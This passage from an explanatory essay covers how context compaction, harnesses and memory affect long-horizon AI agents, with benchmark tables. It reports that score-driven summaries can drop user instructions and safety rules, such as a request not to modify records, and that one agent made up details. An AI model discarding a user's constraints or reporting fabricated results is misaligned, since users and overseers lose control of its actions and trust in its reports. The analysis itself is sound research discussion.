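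RL seems well suited to this problem. An outcome reward gives an agent no more for giving up than for searching further and failing, so the agent loses nothing by continuing. On questions the model sometimes answers, a group of attempts contains both successes and early exits, the mix GRPO needs. Xia and colleagues didn't train the models, so their work doesn't test this idea.

### What a summary loses

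Harnesses commonly keep a long attempt within the context by compaction:

1. The agent works until its context reaches a set length.
2. The model writes a summary of the goal, what it has found and what remains to be done.
3. The harness removes the old text and puts the summary in its place.
4. The agent continues from the summary, and the process repeats when the context fills again.

A detail survives only if every summary keeps it. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction has about an 82% chance of surviving ten summaries.

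Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of managing context. The table gives results on BrowseComp for summaries at 32,000 tokens and for sub-agents, which do part of the work in a separate context and return only a short report:

| Model and method | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | No answer within the limits | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
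| Qwen3.5, summaries | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Qwen3.5, sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |
| GLM-4.7, full history | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 28 |
| GLM-4.7, summaries | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 63 |
| GLM-4.7, sub-agents | 44.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% | 66 |

Summaries almost eliminated early exits, but many attempts ran out of turns instead. The agents also made more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain came from searching more. On benchmarks where early exits were less common, making several ordinary attempts, discarding those that ended in doubt and combining the rest could work as well as context management for the same number of tool calls.

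Compaction helped much less in *LOCA-bench*. With 128,000 tokens of data, it lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 36.0% and raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 21.3% to 24.0%. With 75 test cases, differences this small could be due to chance. Summaries might have helped more with search because a web search may need only a few of the facts it turns up, whereas filling in a spreadsheet may need nearly all of them.

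Developers can use RL to train a model to write better summaries. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) describes how the London company General Reasoning trains a model to summarise and to do the task at the same time. In the simplest version of this idea, writing the summary counts as one more action and is rewarded according to the score for the whole attempt. If attempts usually fail when the summary omits a file's location, training makes summaries that include it more likely. The account gives no measurements of how much this helps.

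This training preserves only what affects the score. Suppose the user who reported the date bug also asked the agent not to change any stored records. If the tests check only for the crash, a summary that drops this request scores as well as one that keeps it. *Governance Decay*, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, found that compaction can erase safety rules in this way, because a rule may not matter to the task until the agent breaks it. A harness could avoid the problem by copying the user's original instructions word for word into every new context.

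General Reasoning also lets its agents write notes to files and search their own earlier work. A search can recover a detail the summary left out, but only if the agent realises something is missing.

### The same model in different harnesses

Decisions about what information to keep can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long histories.

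| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap is 36 points when both are measured at maximum effort and 45 points when both are measured at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

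Because the model and the games were the same, the comparison shows that a capable model can fail because of what its harness discards. The retained reasoning and the compaction changed together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that other work would benefit as much, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a coding agent can recover much of its progress by reopening the files it has edited.

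The comparison also doesn't measure progress over time. TNW notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in that same harness, 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output to about a sixth. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support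 the finding.

OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The Standard harness therefore removes something the models learned to depend on. Part of the gap may come from this mismatch between training and testing, and a developer could reduce the mismatch by running RL in several harnesses.

Zeng and colleagues provide a test by researchers outside the companies. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the same tasks, with 128,000 tokens of data, in four arrangements:

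| Harness | Success |
|---|---|
| Plain loop | 34.0% |
| Researchers' version of programmatic tool calling | 40.0% |
| Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling | 49.3% |
| Claude Agent, Anthropic's full agent framework | 26.7% |

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that uses the tools and returns only the result. For example, a program can go through every page of a catalogue and return only the products that are low in stock. This keeps the context short and makes the agent less likely to stop after the first page.

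The more elaborate framework did worse than the plain loop. Claude Opus 4.5 used it to start many sub-agents, but sometimes didn't give them the tools they needed. The model then had to do the work itself in a context full of useless reports, and made up some of the details.

### How much ability lies in the model

Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential open measurement problem in the field to be how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness. They found far more papers on coordinating agents and recovering from errors than on the basic agent loop, but perhaps only because changing a harness costs less than retraining a model. None of the papers they surveyed contains a controlled comparison that settles the question.

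Such a comparison would test several models in several harnesses, but it still might not give a single figure for how much the model and the harness each contribute. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the Standard harness added 55 points, and then moving Astra to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort added another 36. Suppose Sol would have scored 30% in the Provider Adapter. Changing the harness first would then have added 22 points, and changing the model afterwards would have added 69. The contribution credited to each change depends on the order, because a stronger model may make better use of the same harness.

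### Learning on the job

An employee who maintains a program for six months learns which tests are unreliable and what the manager means by "finished". A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so an agent doesn't improve in this way. Some people argue that this is the real barrier to reliable work on long tasks. More RL before release wouldn't remove it, because developers can't include the habits of every workplace in the training tasks.

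The people METR times are, like the agents, new to the code in each task, so a lack of learning on the job can't explain why agents fail at tasks those people complete. It could explain part of the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in ordinary work.

The reply is that notes and a long context can do the same job as changing the parameters. An agent can record what it learns in a file and read the file before its next task. It would have to select what to keep, because 100 bug fixes at the SWE-bench average of 131,000 tokens per attempt would produce about 13 million tokens, and ZenML puts current context windows at around one million.

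Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that a model can learn a lot without changing its parameters. It had to work out the games as it played, and in the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In another harness, where ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find routes through a maze game with guards, then added others for combat and moving patrols. But it scored lower in the Standard harness, which suggests that its notes captured only part of what it had learned, even within a single game.

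Evidence on memory across many sessions is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 test of seven systems, some with long contexts and some with separate memory stores. The systems' accuracy averaged 27.9% and fell as later information revised earlier facts. Another study found that memory became less reliable as irrelevant sessions accumulated, well before the store was full. An employee's job involves both problems, since procedures change and most past conversations are irrelevant to today's task.

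KellyBench is a harder test, in which General Reasoning's agents build prediction models and bet on a full season of English football. All the frontier models tested lost money. ZenML cautions that even an excellent forecaster might not profit from an efficient betting market, so the losses are weak evidence that the agents failed to learn.

Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers that build tests of whether agents improve from one job to the next. One of them, SWE-Bench-CL, arranges bug reports from the same project in the order they occurred, so researchers can see whether fixing earlier bugs helps an agent with later ones.

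RL could teach an agent to keep better notes. Chen and colleagues describe MemPO, a 2026 method that trains a model to decide what to retain based on how useful the information later proves. Extending this across jobs would make credit assignment harder, because a note written on Monday might not help until Friday.

A developer could also keep updating the model after release. SEAM, another 2026 method, leaves the main model fixed and instead trains a small add-on from records of successful attempts. This training requires knowing which attempts succeeded, and much ordinary work has no automatic check. If an agent records a failed attempt as a success and learns from it, it will repeat the error. A person can find and delete a bad note in a file, but correcting a bad lesson stored in parameters usually takes more training.
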